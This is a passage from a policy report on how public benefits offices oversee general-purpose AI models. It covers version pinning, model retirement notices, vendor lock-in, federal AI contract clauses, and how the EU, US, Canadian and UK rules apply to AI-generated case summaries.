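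### Pinning a version and preparing for its retirement

An office can delay these changes through version pinning, staying on one fixed release instead of receiving updates automatically. Software that calls a model directly can usually request a release by a dated name, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. The office can then test the next version while the old one still handles applications. Caseworkers who use an ordinary chat window generally can't do this, because the provider decides which model they use.

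Pinning also has a drawback. A newer model is often more accurate overall, so an office that stays on the old one for too long keeps making errors it could have avoided. The rest of the system can also change while the model stays pinned. The office may change its prompt or update its manual, and New York's technology office kept revising the content behind MyCity, which the auditors thought might explain some of its inconsistency. Each such change is a reason to rerun the test.

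Eventually the provider withdraws the pinned version. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialized variants and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires something faster. In October 2026, however, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in January 2027, three months later, and did not explain the shorter notice. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, according to its *Model deprecations*. It announced the retirement of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 September 2026 and withdrew it on 30 November, about 14 months after the date in the model's name. It also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each current model, which gives customers more time to plan than the notice alone. Google announces a model's retirement date once the next stable version is out, and blocks new access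 a month before retirement.

Retirement dates also depend on where the office buys the model. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service, listed 14 October 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-4.1, three months before OpenAI's own shutdown date for the model.

When Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail, which disrupts work but is easy to notice. Microsoft instead moves customers with standard types of deployment to a newer version automatically, region by region. That keeps the service running, but an office that missed the notice could start deciding cases with a model it had never tested. A failed request is safer for oversight, provided staff can process applications by hand for a few days.

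Whether 60 days' notice is long enough depends mostly on whether the office already has a test set. If two caseworkers each spend half an hour on every file, deciding the correct answers for 1,000 files takes 1,000 hours, enough to occupy about three people full-time for the whole notice period. Once those answers exist, software can run a new version on all 1,000 files overnight, and reading 30 cases that only the new version got wrong takes about 15 hours. The office still has to correct the answers when the rules change and add recent cases, but that is far less work than building a new set. It should keep its own copy of the test set because OpenAI scheduled its testing dashboard to shut down on 30 November 2026.

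An office may not be able to repeat a test exactly. In October 2026, Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the latest version of its programming interface, and its newer models already accepted only the default value. An office that had tested an older Claude model at temperature zero would have to test the replacement model under different conditions and run each case more times to allow for the extra variation in its output.

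Contracts can secure some time for testing. According to Zava's *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (2026), a US federal clause asks contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to provide access to a new version before the old one is discontinued, for 30 days if the new version is major and 15 days if it is minor. Either period would be more than enough for an overnight test run but far too short to build a test set.

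An office that can't pin its model to one version can at least watch for unannounced changes by running the same 200 cases every week. If the chatbot normally repeats its earlier decision 95% of the time, about 10 decisions will differ in an ordinary week. If 25 differ, something has almost certainly changed, and the office should run the full test before it relies on the chatbot again.

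## Procurement: lock-in, withdrawn models and contract terms

An office that runs a weekly test and finds a harmful change in the model still has to get the provider to reverse it. If the provider refuses, the office can only accept the new version or leave. The provider has less reason to agree if it knows that leaving would be slow and expensive for the office. Economists call this dependence lock-in, and it affects how much oversight an institution can demand as well as how much it pays.

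### How lock-in weakens a buyer

Lock-in usually results from sensible decisions. The benefits office's programmers connect the chatbot to the case files with the provider's own software. Caseworkers learn which requests it handles well and save hundreds of prompts that suit it. Their past conversations are stored in a format that other products can't fully read. The security team spends months approving the product, and little of that work applies to a rival product.

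Suppose the office pays its current provider $100,000 a year. Switching would cost $120,000: $30,000 to convert records and rebuild connections, $50,000 for a new security review, and $40,000 to retest the prompts and retrain staff. Over a three-year contract, that comes to $40,000 a year. The current provider could charge almost $140,000 a year and still be cheaper than switching to a rival that charges $100,000.

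The provider can use the same margin to refuse requests. Even if complete logs would save the office $25,000 a year in staff time spent reconstructing disputed cases, the office will stay with a provider that won't supply them. Before signing, it could have chosen a rival that would. An office is therefore in the best position to ask for logs, notice of changes and exit terms before it starts using the product.

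General-purpose models should in some ways be easier to switch away from than the tools they replace. The scoring tool's weights came from one contractor, but several companies sell comparable general-purpose models, and a plain-language prompt works at least roughly on any of them. Coding agents can also now do much of the rebuilding of software connections. The office still has to test the old prompts on the new model, though, and easier rewriting doesn't shorten the security review.

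The best evidence on lock-in comes from cloud computing and ordinary business software. An investigation of the cloud market by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority, completed in July 2025, found that fewer than 1% of customers switched provider each year. It also found that technical differences between services and fees for moving data out made it harder to leave. Without that second finding, the low switching rate would be weak evidence of lock-in, since satisfied customers stay too.

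In a 2024 review by the US Government Accountability Office, officials at five of six agencies similarly described restrictive software licences that had raised their cloud costs or limited their choice of provider. A vendor can, for example, charge customers more to run its software on a competitor's cloud. These findings predate most government use of language models, but they are relevant because agencies often buy models through the same cloud accounts. New York's MyCity chatbot, for instance, ran on Microsoft's AI service.

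### From $1 offers to usage-based pricing

A very low introductory price can speed up lock-in, because staff adopt a product before anyone has to decide whether it is worth its normal price. After Russian spies broke into government networks in the SolarWinds hack, Microsoft offered federal agencies free security upgrades for a limited period. ProPublica reported in 2024 that many agencies later paid for the upgrades, partly because replacing them would have been costly and disruptive.

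AI companies made even cheaper offers in 2025 through OneGov, a programme in which the General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates software deals for the whole federal government. That August, OpenAI offered ChatGPT for a year at $1 per agency, and Anthropic offered Claude for $1. Google followed at 47 cents per agency.

An agency with 10,000 users would pay almost nothing under such an offer. If the price then rose to an illustrative $20 per person a month, the annual bill would be $2.4 million. The agency could refuse to pay, but by then its users would have spent a year learning the product, and some would have stopped using whatever it replaced.

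The offers also had advantages. Agencies got capable tools almost free, and they could try two or three at once because several companies made offers within weeks of each other. An agency that does this and keeps its prompts and test cases in its own files may end up less dependent on any one vendor than if it had bought a single product at full price. The danger is greatest for an agency that takes one offer and has no plan for when it ends.

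Anthropic began charging agencies by usage in October 2026. This makes the cost visible from the start, and an agency can reduce its use gradually while it moves to a competitor. Oversight also adds to the bill, because the agency pays for every test and replay, but the amount is probably small. If processing one application costs 8 cents, running 1,000 test cases five times each costs $400, and replaying a disputed case 100 times costs $8.

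A usage-based bill can help auditors. If the provider charges the benefits office for 120,000 requests but the case files account for only 100,000, the auditors should find out what the other 20,000 were for.

Other OneGov offers still have an end date. An October deal with a Maryland firm, for example, discounts licences and pilots through September 2028 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*). An agency that accepts such an offer knows when its bargaining position will weaken and can have a tested alternative ready by then.

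### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The largest known test of switching AI suppliers began as a dispute over contract terms. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic insisted on limits. In early 2026 the administration ordered an end to the use of Anthropic's software, and the Pentagon had six months to remove it.

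People who used Claude there expected the change to take 12 to 18 months, two or three times as long as the deadline allowed. One reason was that security officials approve a system together with its components, so a team that replaces the model in an approved system may have to get the system recertified. The team also has to choose a replacement, adapt the prompts and test the result before any new approval can be finished.

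The estimates may have been too pessimistic. They came from people who would have to do the work and may have preferred to keep Claude. A firm deadline can also make officials approve things faster. Accounts from October 2026 conflict on whether the removal was complete, so they don't show whether the estimates were right.

Part of the difficulty may be deciding when a model has been completely removed. A department can cancel its own subscriptions while a contractor's product still runs on the same model, and an official who knows only about the subscriptions could sincerely report that the removal is complete. Outsiders can't use the public AI inventory to check, because the Defense Department is exempt from it. An institution that wants to be able to remove a model needs a list of every system that depends on it, including systems bought from someone else.

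The Pentagon is an unusual buyer because it runs some software on classified networks, where approvals are especially demanding. A county benefits office would have a simpler review but might have only one or two people to do it. In either case, a hurried switch puts pressure on staff to skip tests that a careful one would include, so an institution needs more time to switch safely than to turn the old model off.

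### The June 2026 withdrawal

Customers can also lose a model because of a dispute they have no part in. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's October analysis of the administration's AI policy. The withdrawal affected all of the company's customers and lasted until 1 July.

If the benefits office had relied on one of them, it would have been without its chatbot for about 12 working days. At 100,000 applications a year, the office receives roughly 400 each working day, so nearly 5,000 people would have been waiting by the end. Version pinning would not have helped, because the pinned version itself was unavailable. A contract with Anthropic would have helped little, because a company can't promise to supply a model the government has forbidden it to sell.

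An office could have kept working if it had already tested a second model. This could have been one of Anthropic's older models, since the order took away only two models, or an open-weight model running on the office's own machines. But an office that chose its substitute on the morning of 12 June would have been deciding cases with a model whose errors it had never measured. A sensible precaution is to run the regular test set on the backup too, and to write down in advance who may switch to it and which applications must wait for a caseworker.

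### Three versions of a federal contract clause

Contracts can do more about ordinary updates and planned retirements. In memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, OMB told federal agencies buying AI to protect themselves against lock-in with terms on, for example, the portability of data and models. It also told them to stop vendors from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* connects that rule to GSAR 552.239-7001, a standard clause that GSA has since written for its government-wide contracts.

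GSA released a draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), in March 2026 and a heavily revised version in June. *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) compares the two. The final text took effect on 19 October as a "deviation", which lets GSA apply it as policy while formal rulemaking continues. Contracting officers decide whether to add it to existing contracts, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), so an agency with an older contract may not have these protections.

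| Term | March draft | June draft | In force since 19 October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a successor model | "Reasonable effort" to allow 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one | Adds 30 days' notice before replacing a model | Same periods and "reasonable efforts", with an exception when another company controls the retirement |
| Harmful changes | Notice within seven days of identifying one | Same deadline | Same deadline, but only for a "material change" |
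| Agents' actions | Summary of steps, with links to sources and excerpts | Contractors must still disclose intermediate steps | Summary of the steps that the system performs and records |
| Government testing | At any time, with tools the contractor must supply | Government keeps the right | Government keeps the right; contractor makes "best efforts" to supply tools |
| Deletion at the end | All copies and backups, with written certification | Deletion must be permanent | Also names fine-tuned weights, embeddings, indexes and caches |
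| Suspending the model | Until the contractor resolves performance issues | Same | At any time |

### Successor access and notice of changes

The clause required only "reasonable efforts" from the start, so this wasn't a concession that contractors won. A contractor who makes those efforts but fails to provide 30 days of overlap hasn't broken the contract. The March draft was even weaker in one respect, because the parties to an individual order could revise the paragraphs on model changes, portability and data handling, though not those on agents' records and government testing.

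The exception in the final text matters most to agencies that buy through a contractor. Zava explains that when another company controls a model's retirement, the contractor has to pass on that company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide the successor once it becomes available. Anthropic gave 61 days' notice for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a contractor who waited the full five business days would have left the agency with 54 days. If OpenAI gave only two weeks' notice, the minimum it promises for preview models, the same delay would leave the agency with one week.

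The exception addresses an objection from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, an association of federal contractors. In its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the coalition argued that a contractor who builds on another company's model has no leverage to obtain advance notice of changes and may learn of them only from published release notes. This fairly describes a small contractor's position, but the agency needs the same testing time whoever controls the model. An agency that depends heavily on one model therefore has a good reason to buy it directly.

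The seven-day rule covers changes that increase bias, weaken safeguards or make answers less accurate. The week begins when the contractor identifies such a change, so a contractor who never looks for one may never owe notice. Even if the contractor meets the deadline, the benefits office could process about 2,000 more applications before it hears of the change. GSA also narrowed the wording. Both drafts covered any change that "materially increases" output bias, while the final text, as Will quotes it, covers only a "material change that materially increases" it. A contractor could argue that a small adjustment to a model isn't a material change even if its effects are large.

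An office therefore can't rely on the contractor to detect changes. Its own weekly test would also give it evidence if the contractor disputed whether a change was material.

### Agents' records and government testing

GSA's March draft required contractors to document what happens between a request and an answer by providing a summary of intermediate actions, the reasons for sending a request to one model rather than another, and links to retrieved sources with the relevant excerpts. An excerpt can show that the agent found the wrong person's record, an error that would not be visible in a summary entry such as "Searched wage database."

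The final version, as Zava describes it, requires a summary of recorded actions, model choices, retrieval sources and access by human reviewers. The agency must be able to get this summary, and an audit trail for administrators, through a documented software connection. But the duty covers only the functions that the system performs and records. If a required capability doesn't exist when the contract begins, the contractor can develop it on a best-efforts basis and offer an alternative in the meantime.

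That flexibility makes sense for a new kind of product, but it could reward a contractor for recording little. An agency can reduce this risk by asking for a sample record during the pilot and buying only if the record is adequate. A summary will still leave out much of what an auditor needs to reconstruct a case. GSA at least does not overstate the summary's value, describing it in the clause as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". That description fits the research on models' stated reasons.

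The June draft also required contractors to restrict human access to government data, partly by keeping logs that track processing "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data". Such a log might show that the system handled a request at 10:14, but not which application the request concerned or what the system answered. This protects applicants' information from the contractor's employees, but the agency has to store the prompts and answers itself if it wants an audit trail.

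Both drafts made that easier by treating prompts, system prompts, answers and logs as data the government owns. An agency could then publish a system prompt that a contractor had written for it, even though many vendors would prefer to keep such prompts secret. The final definitions leave more with the contractor. They exclude contractors' own material from the government's outputs, including material developed independently of the contract, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A contractor could plausibly claim that this exclusion covers a prompt it uses for all its customers, so an agency should settle who owns the prompt before it signs.

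The government's right to test is one of the strongest terms in all three versions. The government can run its own automated benchmarks on the system as deployed, including the contractor's prompt, filters and retrieved documents. The March draft also let the government withhold its test questions from contractors, which would stop them from tuning a product to pass. But a contractor accused of poor performance might then be unable to check whether the test was fair.

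Critics worry more about what the government will test for. The list includes "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she didn't know exactly what that meant (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Since the government can now suspend a model at any time, an official could use a vague standard to punish a disfavoured provider, and the agency's caseworkers would again suddenly lose their model. The suspension right is still useful to an agency that finds a model wrongly refusing benefits, because the agency can stop using it without first having to argue about the cause.

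### Taking the records and leaving

In March, GSA proposed to ban proprietary technologies that "create vendor dependencies" and to require open formats even for the AI systems themselves. Under a literal reading, vendors probably could not have sold the government a commercial language model. The June draft focused on the government's data. It required contractors to support the export of conversations, uploaded files and knowledge bases in standard formats, with enough description of their structure for another service to use them. It also barred contractors from imposing extra costs that materially impaired a move to another service.

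The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement replied that contractors might have to take apart large software platforms or reveal trade secrets to comply. It asked GSA to accept standard export tools and to drop the ban on additional costs. Accepting standard tools is reasonable if they produce usable records. Dropping the ban would allow the kind of exit charge that the British competition authority criticised.

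Exporting records doesn't make the model portable, because the contractor keeps the underlying model. Letson and colleagues note that the June draft expressly protected source code, model weights and trade secrets. The benefits office could take its system prompt and 100,000 old conversations to a new provider, and an auditor could read them all, but nobody could rerun them on the original model once the old provider had retired it.

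Deletion can then destroy any data the office failed to export. When a contract ends, the contractor must delete the government's data, including copies and backups. The final text extends this to fine-tuned weights, a model's numbers after further training for the customer, and to embeddings, the numerical codes that software uses to search documents. This is good protection against a former contractor profiting from applicants' files. But someone refused a benefit in the contract's last week may appeal months later, and her lawyer will want the record of that decision.

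The contractor can postpone deletion if the government directs it to in writing. Before the contract expires, an office that is leaving should therefore export everything, have someone open a sample of cases in the new system, and send a written instruction covering any records it still needs. The Coalition objected that contractors can't instantly purge every backup, some of which sit with cloud companies, and that courts sometimes order them to preserve data. These practical objections are sound, and a fixed schedule for deleting backups would address them better than a promise of immediate deletion, which contractors can't keep.

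### Which systems the clause covers

The clause applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a material feature and the model handles government data. GSA's June draft exempted models embedded in common products such as word processors, but the final text covers AI-enabled document and productivity tools. This change matters because an agency may get its first general-purpose model as a new feature in software it already uses. The clause also overrides conflicting terms that an employee accepts by clicking a box, according to the Wiley alert.

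The clause generally does not cover a contractor's internal use of AI. Suppose an agency pays a company to assess applications and receives only the finished assessments. If the company replaced its scoring tool with a chatbot, the clause might not apply unless the contracting officer had specifically included that use. The change would matter to applicants as much as one made inside the agency. An agency that buys such a service should ask separately which models the company uses and require notice when they change.

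Rules about foreign control could also leave agencies with fewer alternatives. The March draft banned foreign AI systems, including components that non-American entities had developed. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir were among the companies that objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI from the June draft. Under the final text, prime contractors don't have to pass the foreign-control requirements down to models whose code and training data are public, but they do have to for models whose weights alone are public. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so there is a conflict between security and having a model that no provider can withdraw.

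### How GSA answered the objections

GSA received more than 75 comments over the summer, and Palantir wanted it to drop the clause entirely. An agency spokesperson said that GSA was incorporating feedback to reduce duplicate burdens, clarify definitions and improve "commercial workability". GSA did not explain each choice. It had said in its notice on the March draft (GSA 2026) that it would consider companies' comments but not formally respond to them, and in the autumn it did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison with the final text.

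Contractors got some of the changes they wanted. The Coalition had complained about having to report even minor breaches of the clause within 72 hours, and the final version requires this only for material violations. It had also objected that the limit on a contractor's liability for the cost of shutting a system down was left blank for the contracting officer to fill in, and GSA set it at 25% of the affected order. But GSA also extended the clause to productivity software and strengthened its right to suspend a model.

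The Coalition's most useful proposal was that GSA negotiate government terms with the model companies itself, instead of leaving each contractor to do so, and publish a list of the companies that accept. Contractors say these companies' terms are non-negotiable. Model companies would probably resist promising every agency long evaluation periods and detailed records, but GSA has far more bargaining power than a small contractor and already negotiates OneGov discounts with some of them. It could ask for version access and exportable logs in those negotiations, before agencies have built a year's work around the product.

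## Which legal duties survive the change

A woman who loses her benefit usually can't enforce the benefits office's contract with an AI company, so she has to rely on public law. Whether public law still protects her after the office switches to a general-purpose model depends on what each legal duty attaches to. A duty attached to a product ends when the office retires that product, unless the replacement falls under the same rule. A duty attached to a use lasts as long as the office uses AI for that job. A duty attached to the decision itself, such as the American requirement to give notice and a chance to be heard, applies whatever tool the office uses.

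Suppose a caseworker has to decide from an 80-page file whether a man qualifies for a disability benefit. Her office used to put such files through a scoring tool. Now she asks a general-purpose AI assistant for a one-page summary and makes the decision herself. The EU, the United States, Canada and the UK all have rules that might cover that summary.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts most of its duties on "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that a system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product or because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes judging whether people qualify for essential public benefits. The duties therefore attach to a product, but its intended purpose determines whether they apply.

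Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to log events automatically. Article 13 requires the provider to give the deployer instructions that cover the system's accuracy, its limitations and how to interpret its output. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, including by staying alert to automation bias and by disregarding or reversing an output. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the instructions and to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system helps decide their case and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

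These duties cover each of the three oversight guarantees only in part. Article 12 doesn't specify what a log for a benefits system must contain, so a log without the full prompt might comply. The six-month minimum for keeping logs may also end before an appeal is heard. The information that Article 13 requires goes to the office, so the applicant may never see it.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act is the most important article when an institution replaces a specialized tool with a general-purpose model. A company that sells a scoring tool for benefits decisions is its provider and has the provider's duties, but the maker of a general assistant doesn't usually sell it for that purpose. If an institution repurposes a general-purpose system in a way that makes it high-risk, Article 25 treats the institution as the provider. A benefits office that did this would, on paper, have more duties than before,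 because it would have to manage risks, write technical documentation, test accuracy and assess its own compliance before using the system.

The office may be unable to carry out a provider's duties, because it can't document training data it has never seen. The original provider normally has to cooperate and supply information, but not if it has clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. A single sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the office with much less help in meeting those duties.

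It can also be hard to tell when the purpose has changed. An office that writes a system prompt for disability claims and gives it to every caseworker has plainly changed the purpose. But if one caseworker pastes a file into her own chatbot account, the office could argue that it never put a high-risk system into service.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will now apply to Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The regulation also weakened a duty that already applied. Institutions must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

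The postponement could encourage offices to replace their tools before the duties begin. Systems already in service by then are exempt until their design changes significantly. An office that starts using a chatbot for benefits decisions in November 2027 could therefore avoid duties that would apply if it waited until January 2028. The advantage should be temporary, since the 2024 text required public authorities to make even unchanged systems comply by August 2030.

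A swap can also bring an office under the Act for the first time. The Act doesn't cover software that only carries out rules written by people, so it would exclude a hand-coded system like Colorado's but cover a language model that took over the same work.

### The American memorandum on high-impact AI

American federal agencies follow the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21. It excludes purely hand-coded systems, but its main duties depend on how an agency uses the AI. A use is high-impact if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision that significantly affects, for example, someone's rights, health or access to government services. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact when it is used as a principal basis for deciding benefits claims or detecting fraud.

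For each high-impact use, the agency must:

- test the AI before deployment
- complete an impact assessment, with a review by someone who didn't help develop the system
- monitor performance and harmful effects
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight
- offer timely human review and appeals where appropriate
- let users and the public give feedback where appropriate

An agency that can't see a model's code or data still has to test it, for instance by sending it questions and studying the answers. Small pilots are exempt under certain conditions, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements.

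If an agency replaces a high-impact scoring tool with a chatbot that does the same job, it has to test and assess the chatbot before deploying it. An update calls for reassessment if it is a "significant modification", roughly one that makes earlier evaluations misleading. The agency may not know whether an update has done that until it tests the new version, so an agency that never tests could sincerely report that nothing significant had changed.

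The memorandum creates no rights for the public, so an applicant can't sue an agency for ignoring it. It also doesn't bind the state and county offices that process most applications for food stamps and Medicaid.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt these practices or stop the use. FedScoop contacted 28 of them for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in the compliance fields for all 90 of its deployed high-impact uses, and had moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. Five departments, including Justice, Health and Human Services, and Homeland Security, neither commented nor posted an updated inventory. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) concluded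 in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had failed to meet even minimal transparency standards.

An agency can also avoid the work by deciding that a use isn't high-impact. The Energy Department did this with two uses of Microsoft's Copilot at a national laboratory. HHS labelled only two of its nearly 450 uses high-impact, compared with 59% at Veterans Affairs and 36% at Justice (FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact'*). The Small Business Administration had identified none, and in September its inspector general called for better classification (FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026)).

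Differences in agencies' work explain some of this variation. For example, Veterans Affairs uses AI to help review colonoscopies. But one change at HHS is harder to judge. Its refugee office receives hundreds of forms a day raising concerns about the safety of children released from its care. In 2024 it listed an AI tool that would recommend which forms to handle first, and labelled the use as affecting safety. The 2025 inventory had a very similar entry under a new title, which described the tool as "narrowly focused on extracting key data points" and not high-impact. The public inventory doesn't show whether the office dropped the recommendations or only changed the description. If it dropped them, the new label may be right, but if it only changed the description, children lost a safeguard because of a change in wording.

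### Canada's impact assessments

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* comes closest to attaching duties to the decision. It covers systems that make or support an administrative decision, which the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* describes as any decision that could affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Before putting such a system into production, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire, like the one the immigration department completed for its visa tool, and its score places the system at one of four levels. Requirements such as outside review and human involvement are stricter at higher levels.

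The department must update the assessment on a regular schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes. A significant modification requires a new assessment and may also require updated privacy, security and legal reviews. Replacing the scoring tool with a general assistant would clearly qualify. A new version of the same assistant might not, because the office would still use it to summarise files, even if its summaries left out more. The next scheduled review should examine the change, but by then the office may have decided thousands of cases with the new version.

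The directive applies to federal departments. It would cover a federal disability pension but not the social assistance that provinces run.

### Britain's transparency records

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires only disclosure. A public body publishes a record of what a tool does, how it works and how people oversee it. The standard covers tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that deal with the public directly. Central government departments have had to use it since 2024. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* encourages other public bodies to use it too. Departments can withhold some information, such as details that would help people game a process.

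The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* suits general-purpose models fairly well. According to the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit (2024), a March 2024 revision separated the information about models and datasets, partly to help departments describe one commodity model with several uses. The recording duty continues after a department switches models, but the record is wrong until someone updates it.

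Departments were slow to publish. The UK government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 59 records that May, all but six of them published in the previous 12 months. The government promised to publish records by the end of 2025 for all in-scope tools that departments had identified by March. *UK Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, a page on the OECD's AI policy site, reports that the government kept that promise and gives a total of 125 records. By August 2026, Tesseract Academy's *Algorithmic Transparency Corpus* contained 136 records from 73 public bodies.

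That is progress, but the promise excluded the public bodies attached to departments and covered only tools that somebody had identified. The Open Government Partnership's *United Kingdom digital governance story* describes how much material departments have to search to find their tools. Departments can find a scoring tool in a contract or a budget, but those records may not show that a caseworker regularly asks a chatbot for summaries.

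### One summary under four sets of rules

The law that applies to the disability file depends largely on whether caseworkers read the file as well as the summary.

| Rules | Caseworkers also read the whole file | Caseworkers rely on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Possibly exempt as preparatory work | Probably high-risk |
| US memorandum, if the office is federal | Probably not high-impact | Probably high-impact |
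| Canadian directive, if the office is federal | Covered, because the summary supports a decision | Covered |
| UK standard, if the office is in a central department | Record required only if the summary significantly influences decisions | Record required |

In the EU, Article 6(3) lets a provider declare that a system listed in Annex III isn't high-risk. The law firm Cuatrecasas lists four grounds: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has completed, detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human assessment, or performs a preparatory task for an assessment. The summary would have the best chance of qualifying on the last ground.

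The Commission's draft guidelines interpret these grounds narrowly, so that none of the exemptions applies if a system's combined outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. Freshfields, another law firm, says a procedural or preparatory component can stay outside the high-risk category only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't contribute to the high-risk purpose. The Act also rules out the exemption for any system that profiles people, which includes automatically evaluating their health or finances. A list of the man's medical letters in date order might therefore be exempt, but a paragraph concluding that his back pain "appears well managed" probably wouldn't be.

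A provider that claims the exemption must still document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database, although the 2026 amendments simplified registration. Authorities can check these records. But if nobody has declared that the office's general assistant is for benefits work, there may be no assessment or database entry to check.

American agencies get no fixed list of exempt tasks. OMB notes that AI can be part of a process in a high-impact category without being a principal basis for the decision. The Office of Personnel Management's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) applies this to job applications. It treats an AI summary of a candidate's documents as generally not a principal basis if the summary refers back to the documents and an official independently reviews the whole record. The memo describes this test as "functional, not formal":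 if officials merely ratify the output, the agency must treat the use as high-impact, regardless of the written procedure.

The memo concerns hiring, but a benefits agency could make the same argument and reduce its legal duties by replacing a score with a chatbot's summary. When the score determined which claims got a closer look, the agency would have found it hard to deny that the score was a principal basis for that action. With the chatbot, the agency can say that the caseworker bases her decision on the file. The required testing and impact assessment then no longer apply, even if the summary influences her more than the score did.

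That argument should fail if the agency also claims large time savings, as the Home Office does for its asylum summaries. If reading the 80 pages takes an hour but the average time per case falls to 20 minutes, the caseworker is probably not reviewing the whole record. The agency's figures on time saved are therefore good evidence of whether the exemption applies, and an auditor should ask for them first.

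Staff shortages make full review less likely. An Agriculture Department IT official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). An agency without the staff to carry out independent review can't rely on that review to avoid the safeguards.

If the caseworker uses her own chatbot account, the legal differences hardly matter, because none of these rules can protect the applicant until the office finds out.

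### The case for exempting preparatory work

Without exemptions, an office might need an impact assessment for software that turns scanned letters into text or sorts them by date. The paperwork would leave staff less time to examine dangerous tools, and they might give up useful ones altogether. The Office of Personnel Management says in *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee* that this was already happening in hiring, where agencies were interpreting the high-impact standard too cautiously while the average federal hire took 87 days. People waiting for a disability benefit also suffer when an office avoids a tool that would speed up its work.

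Exemptions can also reward better design. The hiring memo's conditions include outputs that cite their source documents, access to those documents, and enough sampling to establish accuracy. An agency that met them would have a tool similar to the court assistant that worked well in Los Angeles. That would probably help applicants more than a long impact assessment of a badly designed tool.

The objection is that a tool can strongly affect an outcome without formally deciding it. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, made this point about the hiring memo in FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). For example, if a summary omits a specialist's letter, the caseworker may refuse the claim for reasons that are her own and seem sound. Outsiders also have little information with which to check an exemption.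 Anex-Ries complained that HHS had justified each of its exemptions in about two sentences.

"Preparatory" is therefore a poor category for deciding what to regulate, as is the similar category "supporting texts" in Brazil's court rules. A better test would be whether the next person would notice a mistake. Sorting letters needs little regulation because a caseworker who opens a letter filed under the wrong date can see the error, whereas nothing alerts her when a summary leaves a letter out.

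Canada's graded levels handle the paperwork problem better than a complete exemption, because low-risk uses still carry light duties. When an office uses a model to summarize files, it should at least store the prompt and output and regularly check a random sample of summaries against the full files. It can do both without a long impact assessment.

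## Designs that keep the old tool or its rules in place

An office can avoid some of these problems by giving the general-purpose model only part of the job. The model can read documents while the scoring tool still calculates the score, or it can help programmers write rules that then run without it. The office can also restrict the model to answering questions from approved documents. Any of these designs can use a model that the office downloads and runs on its own machines.

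### Letting the model read while the old tool decides

When the model only reads, the applicant uploads her documents, the model picks out the twelve facts the scoring tool needs, and the tool calculates the score as before. The model may also chat with the applicant and ask for missing documents. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) calls this kind of reading "Model as Sensor", one of thirteen ways it catalogues to combine language models with rules.

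The office keeps its readable weights and its short record. An auditor can reconstruct the decision from the rules and inputs alone. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this as the main strength of rule-based systems. Sign-off may even improve, because the supervisor can check twelve small claims against the documents instead of reading a long draft.

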